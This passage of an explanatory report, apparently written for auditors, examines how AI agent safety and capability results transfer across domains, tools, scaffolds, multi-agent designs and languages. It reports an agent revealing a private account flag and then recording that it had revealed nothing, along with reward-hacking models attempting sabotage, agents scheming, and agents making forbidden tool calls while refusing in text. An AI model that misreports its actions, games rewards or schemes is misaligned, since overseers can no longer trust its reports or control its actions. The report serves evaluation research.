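SafePro's sectors also differ in a little more than the type of work. Each task has its own harmful instruction, and these may be more blatant in some sectors than in others. The judge is prompted to count a run with no output as safe, so a sector with harder assignments could look safer just because agents fail to finish them. The choice of judge matters less. Zhou and colleagues had three models judge three of the agents, and the agents ranked in the same order under each, although Claude Haiku's unsafe rate ranged from 22.3% to 28.1% depending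 on the judge.

It is harder to tell how these results relate to general safety tests. Zhou and colleagues compare SafePro's design with that of six earlier datasets, but they don't compare the same models' scores across them. For example, SafePro's instructions are on average about eight times as long as AgentHarm's. They also note that Claude models did well in earlier safety tests, which fits the pattern of rankings carrying over.

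One experiment in *SafePro* used the same professional instructions to compare how often three models recognise harm with how often they act safely. Zhou and colleagues asked the models whether each instruction was unsafe, with a prompt tuned so that they flagged fewer than 4% of harmless instructions. Gemini 3 Flash recognised 73% of the harmful instructions but behaved safely on only 33% when told to carry them out. The figures were 82% and 44% for GPT-5-mini, and 92% and 78% for Claude Haiku. A test of recognition, such as R-Judge, would therefore overestimate how safely these models act.

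The performance of safeguard models, which screen instructions before the agent sees them, varies even more by domain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard caught 81% of the harmful instructions in retail but 32% in wholesale. A company that does both retail and wholesale would need to test the safeguard in each.

### Data leaks in routine work

An agent can also cause harm when nobody wants it to. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe a joint test that the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea completed in June 2026. It has 12 ordinary tasks with no attacker, and it looks for five kinds of failure:

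- not recognising that data such as a password is sensitive
- giving information to the wrong audience
- breaking an explicit rule about handling data
- retrieving or passing on more than the task needs
- opening records or systems that have nothing to do with the task

Each institute designed six tasks, and both ran all 12 in software they had built separately. They tested the same three unnamed models, ten times per task, and used the same fourth model to play the user and to judge the runs. In the results below, a run is fully correct or fully safe only if it met every applicable criterion:

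| Tasks | Model | Fully correct, Singapore's software | Fully correct, Korea's software | Fully safe, Singapore's software | Fully safe, Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Singapore's six | C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| Korea's six | A | 71.4% | 70.0% | 46.4% | 40.0% |
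| Korea's six | B | 74.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| Korea's six | C | 65.4% | 50.0% | 36.5% | 38.0% |

Model B's safety rate changed with the tasks, even though the model, the software around it and the judge stayed the same. In Singapore's software, it handled data safely in all 60 runs of Singapore's tasks, which cover staff onboarding, meetings and customer service. On Korea's tasks, which include security reports, code migration and flight booking, it was fully safe in only 33 of 55 runs. Model B was still the safest of the three models on both sets, so the ranking was again more useful to a buyer than the rate.

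The institutes' results agreed more closely on safety than on competence. For the same model and tasks, their fully safe rates differed by at most eight points, while their fully correct rates differed by up to 23. On Singapore's tasks, Model B had the highest fully correct rate in Singapore's software but the lowest in Korea's. However, it met the largest share of individual correctness criteria on those tasks in both.

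The two set-ups differed in ways that could have affected the results. Singapore's software alternated turns between the agent and the simulated user, while Korea's required the agent to call the simulated user as a tool. Singapore's also limited the number of steps, which excluded 17 of the 180 runs on Korea's tasks.

Singapore's and Korea's software also differed in how often the safety criteria applied, which affects how to read the safety scores. A rule against putting a card number in an email can't be tested if the agent never sends an email, so the judge marked such criteria "not applicable". In Singapore's software, the judge marked at most 3.0% of the safety criteria this way for any model and task set, compared with 4.6% to 19.1% in Korea's. Model C, for instance, often failed before it could have leaked anything.

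One of Singapore's tasks is almost the same as the retailer's. A customer asks for a refund, but an internal flag marks the account as risky, and the agent must pass the case to a supervisor without revealing the flag. In one run, the agent noted that it must keep the flag private, told the customer about it, and then recorded that it had revealed nothing. In Korea's runs of the refund task and a similar delivery task, models A and C met 83% to 98% of the correctness criteria, yet no more than 20% of their runs were fully safe. The retailer couldn't have learned this from a 90% score for handling refunds correctly.

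### Competence outside software

Much of the evidence that agents can do long, complicated jobs comes from software work. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, summarises that evidence as a time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons on nine existing benchmarks, mostly from published scores. Leaving aside lucky guesses, its model amounts to

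P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·log₂(h/t))),

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%.

In March 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on programming, mathematics contests and science questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on benchmarks where the agent operates websites or a desktop computer. If the horizon is 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use, and β is 0.6 (the value METR assumes where it lacks detailed data), an agent has an 80% chance of completing a 20-minute software task and a 12% chance of completing a computer-use task of the same length.

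Newer models far exceed those levels, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it keeps up to date, still warns that its tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

Software results predicted how fast AI systems improved in other domains better than they predicted how capable those systems were. Time horizons in computer use were about two years behind those in programming but grew at a similar rate. Programming horizons doubled every two to six months. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, taking about 20 months to double. METR calls the individual estimates noisy. Many of the benchmarks have no data on how long the tasks take people, and none covers management or nursing, two of the most common highly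 paid occupations in the US.

The time horizon doesn't always make sense in a new domain, because it assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. This assumption holds strongly for one set of programming problems, but the length of a video has little effect on how hard questions about it are for models. In a test built from freelance programming jobs, the price of a job had no significant relation to whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, which surprised METR because the skills seemed so close to those in other software tests.

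Reid and colleagues give a plausible reason for software's lead. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts with automatic feedback. They call software "the exception rather than the rule" and expect agents to struggle more where checking takes an expert, as in law, or where nobody can say what the best plan would have been. Refunds fall in between. Code can check whether the right amount reached the right card more easily than it can check whether the customer got a fair explanation.

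### Predicting success from what a task demands

Instead of treating "software" or "retail" as a unit, an auditor could try to work out what a task requires and whether the agent has it. Two papers from 2026 take this approach, using ideas from educational testing. In the simplest version, the chance that agent i completes task j is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − bⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the agent's ability and bⱼ the task's difficulty. Normally, researchers learn a task's difficulty by watching agents attempt it. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) instead estimates difficulty from features of the task, which makes it possible to forecast results on tasks that no agent has tried.

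The paper tests these forecasts in two situations that matter for transfer. In one, it hides a random selection of tasks from a benchmark and predicts the results on them from the rest. In the other, it fits the model on three benchmarks and predicts results on a fourth, leaving out agents whose language model or scaffold is new. The second test is harder and more useful, but all the benchmarks consist of coding tasks. Success would show that results transfer from one kind of coding to another, but not whether they transfer to refunds.

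*Agent psychometrics* measures accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Like a rank correlation, the measure depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving them all wouldn't change it.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) covers a broader range of demands. It rates 19,535 benchmark items by how much they require abilities such as semantic memory and social cognition, to infer how much of each ability a model has. No item reaches level 5 on any ability, and few reach level 4. Every item requires some language ability, but 97% require it only at level 1 or 2, so the paper checks whether its statistical model can estimate language ability properly.

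A job that needs more of an ability than any test item did is outside the tested range, even if the test measured an ability with the same name. Calming an angry customer while refusing a refund may well be such a job. Forecasts of this kind could help an auditor choose which new tasks to test, but a retailer shouldn't accept a forecast in place of a test until someone has checked how accurate such forecasts are for customer service.

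### What a pass and a failure each prove

Model B was safe in all 60 runs on Singapore's tasks, in Singapore's software, but its failure rate on Korea's tasks was 40%. An auditor who had seen only the Singapore results would normally be justified in saying, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 5%. That bound is valid only for further runs like those 60, which were ten repeats of just six tasks.

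A single leak would have been more conclusive, because it would have shown that this agent can leak data. Later passes could show that leaks are rare, but not that the agent can't leak. A pass covers only what the test tried, and sometimes less, as when Model C never reached the step where a leak was possible. Li and colleagues make the same point about risks that have no benchmark: "absence of evaluation is not evidence of safety."

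A failure counts against the agent only if the agent was at fault. Baek and colleagues found that the model playing the user sometimes invented approvals or booking details, and an agent that acts on a false approval hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Even a real failure doesn't show how often the agent will fail elsewhere. When the question is whether an agent *can* do something dangerous, such as break into a network, one success is enough to show that it can, while repeated failures may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or instructions.

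### When bad behaviour spreads

Whether a failure in one domain should worry users in another depends on its cause. Many causes are specific to one domain. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of METR's computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, which would hardly matter to an agent that works through text. Research on emergent misalignment shows that other causes can lead to failures across very different domains.

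Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. Afterwards, on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class, so it evidently depended on the assistant deceiving the user as well as on the insecure code.

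*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) examines reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about such tricks and trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat on the coding tasks, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Ordinary safety training on conversations then made it behave well in tests that resembled conversations, but it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, so an auditor who tested only conversations would have passed it.

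Both experiments used models that researchers had deliberately trained on bad behaviour, or prepared to learn it, so they don't show that every lapse in a commercial agent is a sign of a broader problem. But they give an auditor a reason to ask what kind of failure occurred. If the retailer's agent reveals a private flag and then records that it didn't, the retailer should look for the same dishonesty in the agent's delivery and help-page work. If the agent merely can't read a blurred receipt, the retailer only needs to check the agent's other jobs that involve blurred documents.

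## What changes when the agent gets different tools

The retailer's agent does the same job in South Korea as it did in English, but it can now send money. Giving a chatbot its first tools changes its behaviour a great deal. Experiments have also found large effects when an agent swaps one tool for another, moves to a new scaffold or shares its work with other agents, though an auditor might expect these changes to matter less.

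### Refusing in words and refusing in actions

Most safety tests of language models check whether the model refuses a harmful request in writing. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) checked whether the model's actions matched its words. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools for work in six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals, law and education. They then sent the agents requests for prohibited actions, most of which included a jailbreak.

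A run is text-safe (T-safe) if the agent's final message contains a refusal and none of the personal data that the researchers planted in the tools. It is tool-call-safe (TC-safe) if the agent attempted no forbidden call. The GAP measure counts the runs that pass the first check and fail the second:

GAP(x) = T-safe(x) ∧ ¬TC-safe(x),

where x is a run and ¬ means "not".

Cartagena and Teixeira also varied the agent's standing instructions. One version was neutral, one safety version told the agent to check that each action was authorised, and one urged it to use its tools freely. Even under the safety instructions, the agent refused in its text yet made a forbidden tool call in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs (about 5%). This happened with every model. The agent made one forbidden call in 167 of these runs and two in the other 52.

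The 5% is low partly because the models often didn't refuse, and a run without a refusal can't count towards the GAP. Among the runs where a model refused, the share with a forbidden call can be far higher. With instructions that urged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its text 266 times. In 211 of those runs (79%), it had also attempted a forbidden call, which a reviewer who read only its final messages would have missed. Claude had attempted one in 7% of the runs where it refused.

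GAP cases are more serious with some tools than with others. The final message comes after the tool calls, so an agent may open a confidential record, realise what it contains and then refuse to share it. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that reads data counted as forbidden, so this cautious agent gets the same score as one that meant to do harm. The order matters more with a payment tool, because if the refund agent pays a fraudster and then writes a refusal, the money has already gone.

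The models' tool-call scores also need careful reading, because a run with no tool calls counts as safe. Under neutral instructions, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time, so Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's lead to avoiding tools.

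That judgement may be too harsh. Calling no tool is often the right response to a forbidden request, so excluding those runs omits Claude's best behaviour. An auditor could tell caution from inactivity by checking how often the model uses its tools on legitimate requests. DeepSeek V3.2 needs this check because its safe rate rose from 21% to 50% when its instructions urged it to use tools, mainly because the share of runs with no calls rose from 7% to 35%.

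### The same request with and without tools

A GAP case compares an agent's words and actions within one run. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) instead compared separate runs of the same request. The researchers wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three: one in plain chat, one with tools, and one with tools and added pressure to comply. Half of the requests were harmful, which gave 384 harmful sets for each of five open-weight models. The study checked the details of each tool call against twenty fixed rules, so opening a tool didn't count as a violation by itself.

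Their measure covers only the requests that a model refused in chat:

gap = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools) / (all requests refused in chat).

The "other requests" column below is calculated from their published rates:

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, other requests | Unsafe calls under pressure, requests refused in chat |
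|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% | 11% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% | 10% |

The gap ranged from 10% to 52% under ordinary prompting and reached 66% for Qwen under pressure. Qwen and Llama refused nearly the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen's gap was more than twice Llama's, so chat refusal rates are a poor basis for choosing between them.

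Chat refusals do somewhat predict when a given model will make unsafe calls. In all five models, requests refused in chat led to unsafe calls less often than other requests did. Llama's rate was half as high for the refused requests, but Qwen's was still 52%, compared with 62% for the others, so a chat test is a weak guide to Qwen's behavior.

The experiment changed the prompts as well as adding tools. The prompts for the tool versions named specific tools, while the chat prompts didn't mention any, so the wording may account for part of the gap. Low rates can also occur because a model rarely calls tools. Command-R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety instructions narrowed the gap in all five models, from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

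Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesize that safety training mostly rewards good text and may leave the choice of tool calls partly unaffected. Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment supports this, because a model that had learned to cheat still misbehaved in agentic tasks after safety training on conversations. The experiment is better evidence about the cause because the researchers controlled the training.

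### What restoring the refusal signal repaired

Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They recorded each model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the point where it begins its response. Subtracting the average state for harmless chat requests from the average for harmful ones gives a direction:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖.

The refusal signal measures how far a prompt moves the model's state along the direction r. In every model except Llama, this signal was weaker when a harmful request came with tools than when it came in chat. A weak signal also predicted unsafe tool calls in all five models, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.86.

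To test whether the weak signal caused the unsafe calls, the researchers restored it to its chat level and ran the tool prompts again. This removed 90% of the unsafe calls in Gemma, though Gemma had made few to begin with, and only 13% to 34% in the other four models.

Most of the repaired runs ended without a tool call rather than with a safer one. When a model with a restored signal still called a tool, the call was unsafe 80% to 96% of the time. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts. In Mistral and Llama, raising the signal far enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of the legitimate ones.

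The name "refusal signal" also overstates r's link to refusal. Removing r made three of the models refuse less in chat, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. Llama made unsafe calls on 61% of the prompts in the restoration experiment and 29% in the main comparison, so its result is hard to interpret. An auditor with access to a model's internals could use r to help pick out runs worth reading, but would still need to test the tool calls themselves.

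### Adding or removing one tool

The behavior of agents that already have tools can change just as sharply when their tool set changes. In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, Hopman and colleagues (2026) found that removing a single tool could cut an agent's rate of scheming (covertly pursuing goals its users don't share) from 59% to 3%. They had given the agent instructions designed to bring out scheming, so neither rate applies to an ordinary product. But an auditor who tested the agent only with the smaller tool set would have reported that it was nearly harmless, even though the underlying model was the same.

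How often an agent misbehaves therefore depends partly on the opportunities its tools provide. *Mind the GAP* reports a similar spread across six fields, each with its own tools. Claude avoided forbidden calls in 98% of runs on personnel work but only 49% on computer infrastructure. The tools and the type of work changed together, so these results don't show how much each contributed.

One comparison in *Mind the GAP* changed only whether the request named the tool to use, keeping the tools and the aim of the request the same. Naming the tool made no significant difference for five of the models, but it lowered GPT-5.2's safe rate by about 10 points. GPT-5.2 made more forbidden calls in pharmaceuticals, finance and infrastructure when the request named the tool, and fewer in personnel work.

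That comparison doesn't show what happens when a developer renames a tool or moves it up the list. These edits are worth testing even though they look trivial, because translating the instructions and tool descriptions in Chen's study seemed to help in one task domain and hurt in another. Testing them takes little extra work, since the auditor can rerun the same tasks with the same scoring.

When an agent has many tools, testing every combination soon becomes impractical. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varies 12 features of an agent's environment and uses a statistical model to estimate how much each one affects the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. An auditor could use the same method, treating the presence of each tool as a feature, to find out which tools the audit result depends on.

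### The same model in another scaffold

Changing the harness can change an agent's result even when the model and tasks stay the same. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, the agent has to work out the rules by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

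The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories into summaries (compaction).

Those two best scores came from different settings for how much reasoning the model does. Comparing the harnesses at the same setting makes the difference larger in most cases:

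| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The measured benefit of more reasoning effort also depends on the harness. Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one in the Provider Adapter.

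Two months before, OpenAI had reported a smaller jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning between moves and turned on compaction. The official harness had discarded that reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to keep working out the same game. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that suits its models, but ARC Prize itself measured Astra's jump.

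Astra's two scores serve different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model does with the features built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness.

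A buyer should look for both safety and capability results from the scaffold it plans to use. Compaction helps an agent through a long game, but Li and colleagues warn that it can silently drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". They cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions against their users' wishes. A puzzle score wouldn't reveal this problem. In a long exchange with a customer, the refund agent could lose the rule for when to ask for approval.

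### Scaffolds and safety scores

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, made a similar comparison for safety. He ran six models on four benchmarks, which cover bias, truthfulness, wrongful refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, for 60,112 scored answers in total:

| Scaffold | What it adds | Average change in safety score |
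|---|---|---|
| ReAct | A loop with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad | −0.8 points |
| Critic | A second copy of the model that reviews the draft answer | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | Separate calls that each answer part of the question, and a final call that combines them | −7.3 points |

Gringras had decided in advance to treat any average change within 2 points as practically no difference, and the first two scaffolds met that standard. Map-reduce led to about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

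Some of that loss may come from the test rather than the models' behavior. Three of the benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and the map-reduce software often dropped the answer options when it split up a question. In a separate experiment, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions moved three safety scores and a knowledge score by about 5 to 20 points, some up and some down. The two formats are scored differently, so those changes don't show that a model became safer or less safe.

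The average changes are small, but some individual models' scores changed a lot. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8. Those two changes average to a gain of one point. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

His agents answered questions and took no consequential actions. They called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. He used Claude Opus 4.6 to help build the software that tested it, and he asks an independent team to repeat the work.

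Comparisons in which agents do act are fewer and smaller. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) tested two models in two set-ups each, on 26 attacks against the software that an agent runs on. Against GLM-5.1, 5 attacks succeeded in one set-up and 7 in the other. Against MiniMax-M2.7, 4 and 5 succeeded. With only 26 attacks, even a difference of 20 percentage points could easily be chance. The success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 also barely changed between scaffolds in the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform*, and results from the Singaporean and Korean institutes' software differed less on safety than on correctness.

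These results suggest that scaffolds often affect competence more than safety, but there are exceptions. Gringras cites a study of 750 tasks for embodied agents, such as robots, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

### From one agent to several

Dividing a task among several agents changes how much each one knows about it. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) compares a single GPT-4o agent with five multi-agent designs, using test software called SafeAgents. In three of the designs, a central coordinator plans and assigns the work, while in the other two the agents pass work among themselves.

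They used AgentHarm and three other benchmarks of harmful tasks. *RedCode* (2024) tests whether an agent will run risky code, Agent Security Bench covers prompt injection, and SafeArena covers harmful tasks on websites. The figures are the shares of tasks that the system fully completed, so lower is safer:

| Design | RedCode | Agent Security Bench | SafeArena | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5% | 81.5% | 46.0% | 57.3% |
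| Magentic, central | 83.7% | 92.5% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| LangGraph, central | 52.8% | 75.6% | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| OpenAI Agents, central | 69.8% | 70.7% | none | 20.5% |
| Swarm, decentralised | 73.0% | 99.0% | 15.9% | 65.9% |
| LangGraph, decentralised | 24.5% | 84.0% | 17.6% | 27.6% |

The increase from 62.5% to 83.7% on RedCode is the most striking sign that central organisation can make a system less safe. It applies to one design on one benchmark. Of the 11 results for central designs, only three are worse than the single agent's. (The 20.5% for OpenAI Agents is doubtful, because the four published outcome shares for that test add up to 113%.)

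Completion rates can also make an incompetent system look safe. The central LangGraph system completed fewer of RedCode's harmful tasks than the single agent did, but it tried but failed at many more. The single agent attempted 72% of the tasks, whether successfully or not, and the central LangGraph system attempted 88%. All three central designs attempted more of the tasks than the single agent did.

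Arora and colleagues think the way a coordinator delegates explains part of the risk. Magentic's coordinator assigns one small step at a time, such as opening a website or clicking a button, so the agent that takes the step can't see what it is for. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since their main example comes from SafeArena, where Magentic completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent.

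Which part of a system stops a harmful task also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, the coordinator in the OpenAI Agents design stopped 87% of AgentHarm's tasks. With Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, it stopped only 6%, and the agents under it stopped most of the rest. An auditor who found the coordinator reliable with one model couldn't assume it would be reliable with another. GPT-4o is much older than the models companies now use, so these percentages may be out of date.

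### Tool changes that should void a result

A safety result should lapse when the agent gains a tool that can change something outside the conversation, such as one that sends money, deletes records or emails strangers, because the agent had no chance to misuse that tool in the old test. Results for tasks that don't need the tool may still hold, and the auditor can check by rerunning some of those tasks with the new tool available.

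Removing a tool takes away one way of doing harm, so a clean audit result is more likely to hold. However, a bad result may disappear even if the model has not improved. After a drop like the one from 59% to 3%, the earlier failure should stay on record, because the behaviour may return if the developer puts the tool back.

Removing a check on the agent's actions should also void the result. When Cartagena and Teixeira switched on software that blocked forbidden calls, leaks of personal data fell by 6 to 31 points under neutral instructions. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the test could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. If attempts stay the same, then

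harm rate = attempt rate × share of attempts that the check misses.

Suppose the refund agent files a bad request in 4% of cases and the retailer's staff catch 95% of those. Customers then receive a bad refund in 0.2% of cases. Without their review, the rate is 4%, or 20 times as high, even though the agent behaves as it did in the audit.

An agent may even act on the assumption that a check exists. In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that a request was manipulative and that it should not help bypass security. It then tried to read four sets of live credentials, reasoning that the access controls would determine whether the user had permission. The controls blocked the attempt, but other runs of the same experiment had no access controls.

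An agent's capability score should no longer count once the way its memory is managed changes, given what happened with Astra. The auditor should also check that safety instructions survive a long task. If the work is split among several agents, the auditor should run a new safety test on that exact design, since splitting the work can make the system safer or less safe.

Other tool changes might not invalidate the audit results. A calculator can't do much harm, and Gringras found that adding one along with two other harmless tools had little effect on average. Switching to a faster order lookup with the same name, description, inputs and permissions would probably have little effect too. But his results for individual models are a good reason to rerun part of the original test.

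The retailer has added a payment tool and removed the approval step, and either change alone would invalidate its safety result. A new test should connect the payment tool to a dummy account and include requests the agent should refuse. It should score the calls the agent makes, not just what the agent tells the customer. It should also run in Korean, since an agent that calls its tools correctly in English may not do so in another language.

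## What changes when the agent works in another language

"Tested in Korean" can describe several different tests, because language can affect an audit of the refund agent in five places: the customer's request, the retailer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the records and documents the agent reads, and the judge that scores the run. An auditor who translates only the requests tests how the agent serves a Korean-speaking customer in an otherwise English system. But the retailer's real system will contain Korean names and addresses, and probably a Korean refund policy.

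Multilingual benchmarks differ in the same way. Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *BABELARENA*, list which parts each one translates. MAPS, by Hofman and colleagues (2026), extends four agent benchmarks to measure task performance and security in other languages. GAIA-v2-LILT adapts a test of general assistants, and SEATauBench adapts τ²-bench for Southeast Asia. OmnilingualGAIA2 comes from Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*. In this table, "prompts" covers the agent's instructions and those of any model that plays the user or judges the run:

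| Benchmark | Languages, with English | Requests | Prompts | Tool descriptions | Records and documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPS | 12 | yes | no | no | no |
| GAIA-v2-LILT | 6 | yes | yes | no | no |
| OmnilingualGAIA2 | 11 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| SEATauBench | 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| BabelArena | 23 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

MAPS tests an English system with a user who writes in another language. BabelArena is closer to a fully Korean deployment, but a lower score could be due to any of the translated parts.

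### Lost points on ordinary tasks

Caciolai and colleagues gave seven agents tasks on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. Software compares the agent's actions with a list of those each task requires, and a language model judges any free text. The researchers translated the tasks into ten languages, including Spanish and Hindi but not Korean.

Their main measure is pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three independent runs succeeds:

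| Agent | English | Average of ten languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 |

Every agent did worse outside English, but their order hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two columns of scores is 0.94.

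The retailer should be wary of pass@3 itself. If each run of a task succeeds with probability p, then

pass@3 = 1 − (1 − p)³.

Pass@3 counts a task as solved if any of three runs succeeds, which can hide much of a language gap. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time in English and 70% in Korean would score 99.9% and 97.3% on pass@3, shrinking a 20-point gap to less than three. Single-run results are more relevant to a task like a customer's refund, which the agent attempts only once. Claude's language gap was 9.1 points on pass@3, 14.0 on single runs, and 17.5 when all three runs had to succeed.

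Caciolai and colleagues labelled each failed run of three agents by the first check it failed. Outside English, failures for taking the wrong number of actions rose by 5 to 11 points, and failures for a poor written answer rose by 3 to 6. Errors in quantities or categories, such as inviting the wrong people to a meeting, hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the agents mainly got worse at organising their tool use and writing their answers, rather than at reasoning.

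The count of actions is a strict check, though. An agent fails if it leaves a guest off a calendar event, then deletes the event and recreates it correctly. That correction is harmless in a calendar, but a refund agent that repeats an action may pay a customer twice.

Using a larger model didn't close the gap between English and the other languages. Among four sizes of Qwen 3.5, the gap on single runs was 8.1 points for the smallest model and 12.7 for the largest, which was also much better in English. Larger models scored higher in every language, but the share they lost outside English was only slightly smaller. The smallest model kept about 55% of its English success rate in the other languages, and the three larger ones kept about 60% to 62%.

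Kuang and colleagues extend the comparison to languages with much less text online, such as Khmer and Tamil. BabelArena has 699 tasks in each of 23 languages, including Korean. All five models they tested had lower average success in the eight low-resource languages than in the seven high-resource ones. In a sample of failed runs, tool-use and control errors made up a larger share in Thai and Tamil than in English and Chinese. Worse translations may explain some of the drop in success, since their average quality score was 4.28 out of 5 in the high-resource group and 3.91 in the low-resource group.

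Language also affects how much an agent can fit into its context window. On one set of BabelArena tasks, runs in low-resource languages used 1.7 to 2.1 times as many input tokens as the same tasks in English. In OmnilingualGAIA2, up to 44% of the open-weight agents' Hindi runs hit a length limit, and runs that failed for this reason had to be rescored with a higher limit. An auditor who sets the limit from English runs could mistake failures caused by the limit for a lack of ability.

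### Harmful requests

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) changed the language of one part of the system at a time. The researchers gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help carry it out. The requests were in English, Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole. The model could decline to open the page, or open it and then refuse to help.

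These are the results for the four commercial models, which were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1:

| Part in another language | Effect |
|---|---|
| Request | Models opened the page for 39% of requests in English, 44% in Chinese and Hindi, and 71% in the other four languages |
| Web page | Harmful answers fell by about 3 points on average |
| Required answer | Harmful answers rose from 50% to 57% |
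| Instructions and tool descriptions | Models opened the page 6 to 12 points more often |

An auditor who translated only the web pages would have found no language problem. Translating the instructions and tool descriptions sometimes made Chen's agents more reliable, but the last row suggests that it can also make an agent more likely to act on a harmful request.

Opening a page isn't harmful in itself. The share of requests that end in harmful help is

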